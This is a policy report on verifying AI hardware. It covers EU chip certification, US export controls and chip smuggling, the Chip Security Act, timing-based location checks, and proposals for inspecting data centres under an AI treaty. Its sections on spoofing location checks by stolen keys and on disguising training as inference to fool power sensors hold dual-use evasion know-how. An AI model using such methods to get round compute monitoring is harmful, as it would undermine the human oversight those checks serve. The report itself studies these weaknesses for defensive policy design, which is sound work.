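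A foreign state attacking an AI cluster is close to the attacker described at level 5 of the EUCC scheme, but the scheme's hardest tests were developed around other products. ENISA's *EUCC Certification Scheme* page explains that "state-of-the-art documents" set the methods for evaluating particular types of product. At levels 4 and 5, a product must normally either belong to one of two technical domains (smart cards and similar devices, or hardware with security boxes) or match an approved set of requirements for its type. An AI accelerator belongs to neither domain, so its maker would have to help develop suitable requirements, argue for an exception or accept a lower level.

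The maker could also seek a certificate for a small part of the chip, such as the component that stores keys and checks firmware signatures. This would be useful, but a buyer who saw only "certified" on a data sheet could easily overestimate how much it covered. ENISA publishes EUCC certificates, so buyers can check which version and functions each one covers. For any accelerator on the list, the security target would be more informative than the assurance level.

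Certificates last for five years, subject to maintenance and surveillance, according to the French electronics group Thales. NVIDIA releases a new generation of accelerators roughly every year, and a demanding evaluation can take many months, so the largest AI developers could already be ordering the next chip by the time a certificate is issued.

National authorities keep some control after the laboratory finishes testing. Under the existing Cybersecurity Act, they can demand information from a certificate holder, audit it, enter its premises, penalise breaches and, in some cases, withdraw the certificate. Article 88 of the proposed Cybersecurity Act 2 also deals with these powers. In Italy, ACN's *Linee guida NCCA n. 1* (2025) makes the agency responsible for monitoring EUCC certificates issued there. Authorities can therefore already inspect technology companies, but only those that chose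 to seek a certificate, and Italian officials cannot simply enter a chip designer's office in California.

### Product classes in the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 is compulsory where EUCC is mostly voluntary. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must show that digital products meet basic security requirements before they sell them in the EU. The strictness of the check depends on the product's class:

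| Class | Examples of hardware | Check before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Products that the act does not list | The manufacturer assesses its own product |
| Important, class I | Processors and custom chips with security functions, switches, network interfaces | Self-assessment if the manufacturer fully applies recognised standards, otherwise an outside body |
| Important, class II | Tamper-resistant processors, firewalls | An outside body or an EU certificate |
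| Critical | Smart cards, secure elements, hardware with security boxes | As for class II, unless the Commission makes an EU certificate compulsory |

The act's list of classes does not name GPUs or AI accelerators. A modern accelerator checks firmware signatures and can encrypt data, which might make it a processor with security functions. But a product's core function determines its class, and a manufacturer could argue that an accelerator's core function is arithmetic. Even if the accelerator is in class I, a server that contains one is not automatically in that class. The baseboard management controller has no category of its own.

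The maker of an AI server may be able to assess its own product, and even a class I accelerator would not need an outside laboratory if its maker followed the right standards. Chips that a company builds solely for its own data centres probably fall outside the act, because it covers products supplied on the market. It is unclear whether the act covers Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips when customers rent computing time on them but never receive the hardware.

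The act's requirements are stronger after the sale. Manufacturers must deal with vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. A routine security patch does not usually count as a substantial modification.

### Versions, management processors and SecNumCloud

Opponents of certification object that a certificate covers one version of a product, inside a boundary that the manufacturer helped to draw. EUCC allows for updates by letting the laboratory examine the manufacturer's patching process in advance and the certification body reassess a changed product. But examining the process in advance does not establish that each later update can be trusted.

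A dispute over French cloud services shows how much a certification can leave out. SecNumCloud, ANSSI's qualification for cloud providers that handle sensitive data, has included protections against foreign law since 2022. Its nearly 1,200 requirements cover the service, including who runs it and how. In *Europe built sovereign clouds to escape US control*, published by the technology news site The Register in May 2026, Loohuis (2026) argues that the scheme leaves out the processors on which the clouds run.

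Most Intel and AMD processors come with a small management processor that works beneath the operating system. Intel's has its own memory and network software and can share the main computer's network address. John Goodacre, a professor of computer architectures, told Loohuis that a firewall therefore cannot distinguish its traffic from the computer's own. In 2017, Microsoft described how a state-linked group, PLATINUM, had moved data through Intel's remote management feature without the computer's firewall detecting it. The group did not exploit a flaw in the product. It needed working credentials, and in some cases the factory settings, which had no password, were still in place. The machine would therefore have been open to the group even if a laboratory had approved the feature.

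Loohuis also warns that a 2024 US surveillance law lets the government secretly compel hardware makers to help. This part of the argument is weaker, because the law extends to service providers with access to communications equipment, and a company that sold a processor years ago may not have that access. A company that still manages the equipment remotely would be a more likely target.

Aurélien Francillon, a researcher at the French engineering school EURECOM who has built firmware back doors, accepts most of the technical criticism. "There is no direct requirement for firmware backdoor prevention", he says of SecNumCloud in *Europe built sovereign clouds to escape US control*. But he thinks the scheme gives real protection, because it makes providers isolate their administration systems and monitor outside technicians. An attacker has to get through those defences before using a back door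 in the processor. Goodacre replies that a well-resourced state could still get through, for example by altering firmware during delivery. Since tampering by a state is the main fear about sensitive AI hardware, Goodacre's doubt matters more here than it would for an ordinary business.

NVIDIA's newest racks use the company's own Arm-based CPUs, so they don't contain Intel's management engine. Francillon is more worried, though, about the baseboard management controller in cloud servers, and AI servers have one too.

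ANSSI's director, Vincent Strubel, wrote in January 2026 that every cloud service relies on components whose design and updates Europe does not fully control, according to Techzine's *Europe's sovereign cloud has a blind spot*. He described SecNumCloud as a cybersecurity tool, not an instrument of industrial policy. The agency does not expect encryption inside the chip to solve the problem either. It concludes in a position paper that confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is working on it, cannot secure an entire system on its own.

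Strubel gave more detail under oath to a parliamentary inquiry on 30 April (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2026). He said that all the qualified clouds use some non-European technology and that the scheme requires a European provider to keep control of it. His example was S3NS, which is owned by the French group Thales and runs Google's cloud technology. French teams there have the source code and can inspect and test every update before they install it. Strubel conceded that reading code does not reveal every vulnerability. He also said that certification should take account of AI's growing ability to find flaws, and suggested that EU law might one day require products to undergo AI analysis before sale.

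The S3NS arrangement addresses the objection about versions better than a certificate does, because testing continues as long as the updates do. But it requires the operator to have skilled staff every day and the supplier to hand over its code. For an AI cluster, that would mean persuading NVIDIA to open its GPU firmware and the firms that supply the management controllers to open theirs.

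## The case for checking where AI chips are and who holds them

A smuggled NVIDIA accelerator is a genuine chip from a trusted maker, so supplier vetting and laboratory testing would not catch it. Supporters of export control think the danger comes from the user. Large numbers of advanced chips could help a hostile state build AI for intelligence analysis, cyberattacks or weapons, so governments license their sale. But a licence records what the buyer promised at the time of sale, and the chips will work for years afterwards. Supporters therefore argue that officials need a way to check later that the chips are still in the permitted place and with the permitted owner.

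### How restricted chips reach China

In May 2025 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips, and pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes. Caro (2026), in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, contrasts this with Huang's testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026: "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

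Smugglers can easily mislabel a two-tonne rack of AI chips, even though it is hard to hide. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, describes the usual smuggling method. A shell company or distributor legally imports the chips into Malaysia or another third country, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to as many as 10,000.

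*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace several routes by which AI chips reach China, including one through university purchases and another through Southeast Asia. It also examines who owns a $4.6 billion chip importer that was already under American scrutiny. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company over six months.

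The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* points to a smuggling ring that made $2.5 billion from chip sales. In a March 2026 indictment over servers worth about the same amount, US prosecutors alleged that the defendants set out non-working dummy servers to deceive auditors. If so, auditors inspected the hardware and still missed the diversion.

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten schemes, which gives a minimum, and researchers have built statistical models to estimate the rest. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites one estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two leading AI supercomputers by the standards of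 early 2026. Feldgoise warns that the total depends on how much smuggling has escaped detection. It is twice what investigators have found if they have missed half of the smuggling, and ten times as much if they have missed 90%.

### Licences and end-use checks

Export controls apply to a list of goods that need permission to leave the country. On the American list, entry 3A090 covers advanced chips and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. The main test for a chip is its total processing performance, which is roughly the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. NVIDIA's H100 can do about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, well above the main threshold of 4,800.

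Whether a listed chip needs a licence depends on its destination, user and intended use. The exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, and identifies the buyer and everyone else involved in the sale. The buyer may also have to sign an end-user statement, in which they describe the planned use and promise not to pass the goods on without permission. BIS can attach conditions to the licence, such as regular reports or access for inspectors.

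BIS tests these promises with end-use checks. Before granting a licence, it can send an officer to confirm that the buyer exists and plausibly needs the goods. After delivery, an officer can visit to see whether the goods arrived and who is using them. BIS also relies on trade data, intelligence, tips from companies and voluntary disclosures of violations. According to Feldgoise, these methods catch smugglers but are not keeping up with the trade in AI chips, and BIS has few officers abroad.

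American export controls still apply to a chip after its first sale. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) cites a 2018 law that authorises BIS to regulate exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The controls also cover many chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan with American technology, even if they never enter the United States. A German company may therefore need the US government's permission to send such a chip on to China.

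Ownership complicates these rules, because a restricted company can buy through a subsidiary with a different name. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by certain listed firms. It suspended this rule two months later and has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

The list of restricted destinations also changes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule, in force since 19 November 2026, that adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion. Buyers with American parent companies can qualify for an exclusion. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, an executive at an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, who supports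 safeguards but fears "vilifying an entire region". His customers there had already passed background checks and must now meet further compliance requirements.

### The laboratory test for H200 chips

In January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications to sell H200-class chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. An independent laboratory in the United States must first test the product to confirm its technical capabilities. The exporter must also show that the sales will not leave American customers short of chips and that the buyer has procedures to prevent unauthorised access.

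The laboratory checks that the chip is no more powerful than the licence allows, but does not look for hardware Trojans. Once the chip has shipped, BIS depends on the buyer's promises and on later checks.

Critics of the policy question whether the US should pursue smugglers while openly selling chips to China. Tang and Tran argue in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) that H200 sales help Chinese firms cover their short-term shortage of computing power without changing China's push to make its own chips. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer in 2025 that location checks only make sense if the US government cares about restricting China's access. The new licence requirements suggest that it still does, at least for the best chips.

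### What the EU controls

The EU Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821) has the same basic parts. Annex I lists goods with both civil and military uses, and exporters need an authorisation to send them outside the EU. National authorities decide on applications and normally require an end-use statement for an individual licence. However, the list mostly follows agreements among supplier countries. The main one for electronics, the Wassenaar Arrangement, works by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block changes.

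Annex I has had no general counterpart to the American test for AI accelerators. An update that took effect in November 2025 added quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing circuits, but did not copy the thresholds in 3A090. Some AI servers are controlled almost by accident under an older entry for fast computers, which measures arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more. Scientific simulations need that precision, but AI mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. A server with eight H100s probably exceeds the entry's limit, while one with eight of the newer B300s probably does not. The B300 is much faster at AI work, but NVIDIA gave it very little 64-bit capacity.

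Other rules fill part of the gap. EU sanctions ban the sale of advanced chips to Russia. National authorities can require a licence for an unlisted product if it might contribute to weapons of mass destruction, or to military use in a country under an arms embargo. Whether China counts as such a country is debatable, because the EU's 1989 embargo is only a political declaration. A member state can also control unlisted goods for reasons of public security. But most dual-use goods move freely within the EU, so an accelerator could travel from Ireland to Cyprus without an EU export licence.

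Under the regulation, member states should give their authorities the means to check compliance, which may include the power to enter the premises of anyone with an interest in an export transaction. This power would be useful against a European distributor that sells servers to a shell company in Malaysia, but it has little bearing on a European AI developer that imports chips and keeps them, because that developer exports nothing.

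### American officers on European soil

Under international law, one state's officials cannot exercise enforcement powers in another state's territory without its consent. The Dual-Use Regulation does not give American officers a right of entry, so they cannot compel a data centre in Frankfurt to admit them. An end-use check there requires the company's cooperation and at least the German government's acceptance. In China, the commerce ministry must agree to the visit and takes part in it.

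If the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cannot complete a check, it can put the company on its Unverified List, removing the company's access to licence exceptions and warning sellers to be careful. Under a 2022 policy, a company whose government keeps blocking checks can be on that list after 60 days, and after another 60 BIS can move it to the much harsher Entity List. A European cloud provider that needs NVIDIA's next generation of chips would therefore have a strong incentive to allow a check.

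The state with the most detailed rules on AI chips has no authority to search European buildings. European governments do, but they lack equivalent rules to enforce.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would depend less on visits by officials. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the original bill covered chips and computers in export control categories 3A090 and 4A090, and required "chip security mechanisms" before export. A bipartisan group including Democrat Bill Foster introduced a matching bill in the House of Representatives.

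Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. A mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and one of the options is "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), companies could also confirm the location themselves, or the chip could respond to signals that reveal roughly where it is. The Commerce Department would decide which option to require. Rehman is a blogger with no legal background, but her quotations allow a fairly precise timetable:

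| Step in the March 2026 version | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Require a basic mechanism for exported chips | One year after enactment |
| Make rules for reporting failed checks and tampering | One year after enactment |
| Assess stronger mechanisms | Two years after enactment |
| Require stronger mechanisms, if Commerce chooses | Two years after the assessment |

The original bill set the first of these deadlines at 180 days. Under the March version, stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until four years after enactment.

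Rehman also objects to the word "periodic", since an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can move hardware beforehand. Random or short-notice visits, like those used in nuclear inspections, would be better. Auditors would not need to count every chip. Suppose 5% of a large shipment has gone missing, and the auditor picks 59 serial numbers at random from the export records and asks to see those chips. The probability that all 59 are present is 0.95 to the power of 59, or about 5%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding that at least one is missing. This calculation assumes that the operator cannot predict the sample and that the auditor can recognise a fake. To rule out dummy servers, the auditor would have to switch the machines on and have each chip prove its identity by remote attestation.

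The basic requirement in the March version covers any exported advanced chip, so it would apply to data centres in Europe as well as Malaysia. Private auditors could presumably do the on-site checks, which would avoid some of the diplomatic difficulty of sending officials. American law, rather than European law, would be the reason for inspecting European AI hardware.

As of 9 December 2026, the Act was not yet law. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave it a significant boost on 3 December by backing a group of chip export bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that negotiators then included the Act in the annual defence bill, published late on 8 December. The House Rules Committee was due to consider the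 bill on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reports Bloomberg's assessment that Congress was on track to pass the export controls within days. The negotiators may have changed the March wording, so the deadlines above are uncertain. If the deadlines are unchanged and the bill becomes law in December, the basic mechanisms will be due by December 2027.

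### Measuring distance with a signal

GPS is poorly suited to locating chips in a data centre because its signals are too weak to get through the walls and are easy to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* favours measuring how long a message takes to reach the chip and return. This method gives a much less precise location than GPS but is harder to fake.

The check starts at a "landmark", a trusted server in a known place. The landmark sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it and sends back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the random number prevents anyone from preparing the reply in advance.

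A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the signal had at most *t*/2 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip can be no further away than:

*distance* ≤ 200 × *t* / 2 = 100 × *t* km

A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore means the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. It is usually closer, because cables follow indirect routes and the network equipment and chip take time to process the message.

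Suppose a licence permits chips in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 km from a landmark in Singapore. A reply from there takes at least 3.1 milliseconds. If a chip's reply takes 6 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 km of Singapore. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

A slow reply is much less informative, because a 40-millisecond delay could mean that the chip is in China, that the network is congested, or that traffic is taking a roundabout route. Several landmarks would help, because the chip must be within range of all of them, but each must be close enough to rule out the places that matter. Hanoi is about 800 km from Guangzhou, so a 10-millisecond reply to a landmark in Hanoi would not rule out southern China.

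### Spoofing and relays

A cheater can easily add delay, but this only makes the chip look further away. To make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Malaysia, the cheater has to make the reply arrive sooner. A relay in Kuala Lumpur does not help, because the landmark's message still has to travel to Shenzhen and the chip's signature still has to travel back.

A faster link would weaken the check slightly. Radio signals travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond, about 50% faster than light in ordinary fibre. A cautious official could assume that speed and take a 10-millisecond reply to mean that the chip is within 1,500 km, rather than 1,000 km. In the Singapore example, a 6-millisecond reply would still rule out Shenzhen.

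Stealing the chip's secret key is a much more serious attack. A cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur could then sign the messages while the real chip worked in China, so the location check is only as secure as the key. Someone who compromised a landmark could also falsify the timings.

A smuggler can also disconnect the chip, so that the landmark gets no reply. A missing reply might mean smuggling, but the chip might equally be broken or kept on a closed network. The March version of the Chip Security Act would require companies to report chips that fail to confirm their location, after allowing reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. Somebody would then have to investigate, and an on-site visit might be the only practical check for a sensitive European cluster with no internet connection.

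### What CSET found about cost

Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared five approaches for CSET in October 2026: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. They judged each by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timing-based geolocation met all four criteria. The others did not meet the security criterion, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability.

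The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating the cost of each method and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks, Feldgoise told Tavenner. One likely reason is that a landmark can query thousands of chips repeatedly, while each inspection requires travel and staff time. The results depend on the simulation's assumptions, and Feldgoise says timing checks have serious limitations too. CSET recommends letting companies use any method that meets the four criteria, and sees inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results.

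This weakens the case for inspecting every site but strengthens the case for inspecting sites where a chip has stopped responding, since inspectors would have evidence to guide their choice.

### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including NVIDIA, called the proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Industry groups had already asked Congress in July 2025 to fully review technical feasibility before legislating. They argued that the measures could cost too much and still miss their goals.

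Bill Foster gave a different account to MIT Technology Review in November 2026. He said NVIDIA's representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America's summary, they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. Foster co-sponsors the Act, so his recollection is weak evidence by itself.

However, other evidence supports him. Developers have demonstrated the timing method on NVIDIA's H100s, using servers from Google's cloud as landmarks. Transformer also reports IAPS's estimates that the firmware update might cost under $1 million and that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year. The servers would then cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, very little compared with the sums in the smuggling cases. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification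 Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes methods that governments could introduce in about a year, which is also the Act's first deadline.

NVIDIA moved closer to Foster's position on 30 November 2026, when it said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs to use Fleet Intelligence. Customers can use this tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool combines server data with signal travel times. Fleet Intelligence covered over 100,000 GPUs at the time of the announcement, less than a quarter of the 450,000 estimate. NVIDIA also sends staff to customers' sites after delivery.

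So the basic technology works, at least for recent NVIDIA chips. The industry has better reason to doubt a universal mandate, since the Act would also cover other companies' products and the checks would have to withstand smugglers with a strong motive to extract keys. Fears of hidden back doors could also push some foreign customers towards Chinese suppliers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, replies that the software would reveal a chip's approximate region but nothing about its models, data or computations. It also argues that location checks would let the US government approve more exports, because officials would not have to restrict whole countries to stop a few smugglers.

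### Chips in the right place with the wrong user

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with links to China, and the timing of its reply to a location check would be the same.

A chip's location is also hard to interpret without the licence records. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to go to mainland China. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a location check would flag all of these chips, but it could not show which ones had a licence. The March version of the Chip Security Act would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and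 user of every exported advanced chip. This record would make both timing checks and inspections much more useful.

The November 2026 rule from BIS (2026) deals with remote use directly. Data centres now need a licence to use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. To enforce this, officials need to know who the data centre's customers are and how much computing each one uses, which they cannot learn from a chip's location or a count of the racks.

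## The case for inspecting data centres to verify how chips are used

A government that wants to limit AI development would also need evidence of what the chips are computing. If several countries agreed not to train models above a certain size, each could gain by cheating while the others complied, so each would have reason to suspect the others. Supporters of data-centre inspection argue that such a limit would soon collapse unless outsiders could confirm how large clusters were being used.

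The argument gained attention in 2026. In July, Fortune (2026) reported on a letter calling for international coordination on tools to make a slowdown possible. Experts it quoted thought no company could credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would overtake it. In May, the American and Chinese presidents had agreed to hold AI safety talks, although Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that only Beijing announced them as a formal outcome of their summit. There is still no international agreement that limits AI training, so these inspections are only proposals.

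### What the inspectors would enforce

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards superintelligent AI as an extinction risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban is strict enough to rule out a training run like that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

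Any cluster more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips would have to be at a declared site that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a single modern rack has 72 chips, each faster than an H100. The rule would therefore affect many universities and small firms as well as giant data centres.

Other researchers have focused on verification methods without specifying what the limits should be. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, worked out how inspectors could adapt nuclear accounting to chips. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, compared ten ways to detect secret data centres or training runs, including satellite images, customs data, whistleblowers and site visits.

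### An inspection, step by step

Under the draft treaty, each country must first hand over a register of its clusters within 120 days, listing the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips and how they connect to each other. It must then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Owners of small clusters might have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely.

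Inspectors then check the building against its declared plans, looking for rooms the plans leave out. In Baker's scheme, they ask to see a random sample of the registered chips, as in an export audit. They also walk through the server rooms and read the numbers on chips in the racks to check whether the register omits any. Meanwhile, colleagues watch the exits so that nobody can carry chips out of a room before the inspectors reach it.

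Seals and cameras help inspectors detect changes between visits. Each seal has a unique number and shows damage if someone opens the equipment. Cameras point at the racks to catch anyone adding, removing or rewiring chips. Everything that enters or leaves goes through a few monitored gates, which is called portal monitoring. Inspectors count a broken chip as working until they have confirmed its destruction, because an operator could otherwise report chips as scrap and send them to a secret site.

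Wasil and colleagues describe two ways to catch cheating between routine visits. One is continuous monitoring, with inspectors always on site. The other is "challenge inspections", which another country can demand at short notice when it suspects a violation.

Most of this requires little new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, though it takes a lot of labour. The catalogue *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives separate estimates for each measure, assuming strong political support:

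| Measure | Estimated time until ready |
|---|---|
| Register of chips and their owners | Under 1 year |
| Counting chips by identifier | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of entrances and exits | Under 2 years |
| Secure processor fitted beside existing chips | 1–2 years to develop, about 1 more to produce and install |
| Equivalent security inside new AI chips | 3–5 years |

### Working out what the chips did

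The catalogue proposes "compute accounting" to check how the chips are used. The operator would record every job, and inspectors would verify as many of the records as they can. The operator would then have to show that the unverified time is too short for a banned training run.

Verifying how chips are used can require very thorough evidence. By the draft treaty's figures, 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, which is roughly 280,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours in the 90 days between updates of the register, so a banned run of that size would need only 1.3% of them. If the operator accounted for 95% of the chip-hours, the remaining 5% would still be enough for three such runs. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, the whole data centre could not reach it in 90 days, and inspectors could accept much rougher evidence.

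Operators can falsify their logs, so inspectors need something to compare them with. Inspectors could re-run a sample of the declared jobs, but this requires the developer's code and often the model itself, the things the developer most wants to keep secret.

Network traffic is less revealing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on the link between the data centre and the outside world. The device records the time and a hash (a short code that changes if the data change) of everything that passes. The operator must later show that its declared jobs account for the recorded traffic. A hidden model is not much use until someone gets it out of the building, so this method also depends on guards at the gates to stop people from carrying out storage drives.

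Inspectors could also restrict the network. Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange updates to its parameters, whereas answering users' questions in text needs very little outside communication. The catalogue suggests dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything else. Inspectors could verify the cabling with cameras, without seeing any code. But the slow links could hamper permitted services that handle images or video.

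Power use can also indicate what a chip is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current flowing into one NVIDIA H200 while it ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. The step in which the chip updates the model's parameters made training especially easy to recognise.

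That is an impressive result for one chip, but an operator who wanted to avoid detection would try to change the pattern. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded another 680 traces using four ways to disguise training as inference. According to the catalogue, a state could accept 20% slower training if this fooled the sensors. Under its proposal, inspectors would see the code once, while recording the normal power pattern of an approved job, and then watch for departures from that pattern. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites a set of recordings with bursts of training hidden inside declared inference, which is closer to how an operator might actually cheat.

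Measuring a whole building's power use is cheaper than putting a sensor on every chip, but the signals from different jobs overlap. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models one dominant training run among many smaller ones, whose similar rhythms can obscure it. Chips also report their activity through built-in telemetry. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tests this telemetry and notes that many policy proposals assume regulators can reliably recognise training.

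The nearest thing to a field trial so far is a pilot by Amodo, one of the hardware engineering firms covered in Perrigo's (2026) TIME article, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes network taps on a rack of H200s and a system for recomputing declared work. A single rack with a cooperative owner is very different from a hostile state's data centre. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, also conclude that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing.

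As a crude fallback when the evidence is inadequate, the draft treaty requires operators to switch the chips off and inspectors to confirm that they stay off. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a pause agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Better verification tools would allow them to reopen for permitted work. The research is therefore worth doing even if verification never becomes foolproof, because a treaty that allows ordinary AI services to continue is far easier to sign.

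### The comparison with nuclear inspections

Supporters often compare AI limits with nuclear arms control. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that AI agreements, like nuclear disarmament, would fail without a way to check compliance. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest version of each type of nuclear verification system, though weaker early versions did fail.

Much of the routine of nuclear inspections would transfer well to data centres. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities and has over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in place. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia each to carry out 18 short, highly structured inspections a year, mostly to count weapons. Under the earlier INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors waited outside former missile factories for up to 13 years,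 weighing and sometimes X-raying vehicles as they left.

Those X-rays were practical because missiles are so large that inspectors could ignore any vehicle too small to hold one. An AI accelerator, however, fits in a rucksack. The 1991 START treaty also limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers, whereas there are about 20 million advanced AI chips. Random sampling helps inspectors deal with the larger number, but the chips are still easy to hide.

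Baker estimated that the direct costs of inspecting AI chips would be lower than the IAEA's or roughly similar, by which he meant less than ten times as high. The IAEA made about 2,900 inspections a year, and he cited estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centres worldwide. His calculation covers very large training projects. The draft treaty's limit of 16 chips would cover many more sites, at least until their owners consolidated them, so his figures don't show that this treaty would be affordable.

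AI chips are also general-purpose, so the same chip may do permitted work at one time and banned work at another. Nuclear verification, by contrast, relies on physical measurements that experts can check independently. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) illustrates this with the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles, which looked identical from outside, although the INF Treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could use neutron detectors to tell them apart because the SS-20 had three warheads and the SS-25 had one.

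The biggest difference from missile inspections may be that people can copy a trained model. Once inspectors have watched a missile being cut up, that missile is gone. If inspectors discover a banned training run a month after it finished, the developer may already have copies of the model in several countries. AI inspectors would therefore need to catch violations while they are happening, which favours continuous monitoring over annual visits.

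The limit would also have to fall as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for two years, 16 H100s could then do in about 80 days what had previously taken them two years. The draft treaty tries to prevent this by restricting AI research as well, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that research needs relatively few chips and is hard to detect. Inspectors would have to rely more on whistleblowers and on interviews, which the Chemical Weapons Convention already lets its inspectors conduct.

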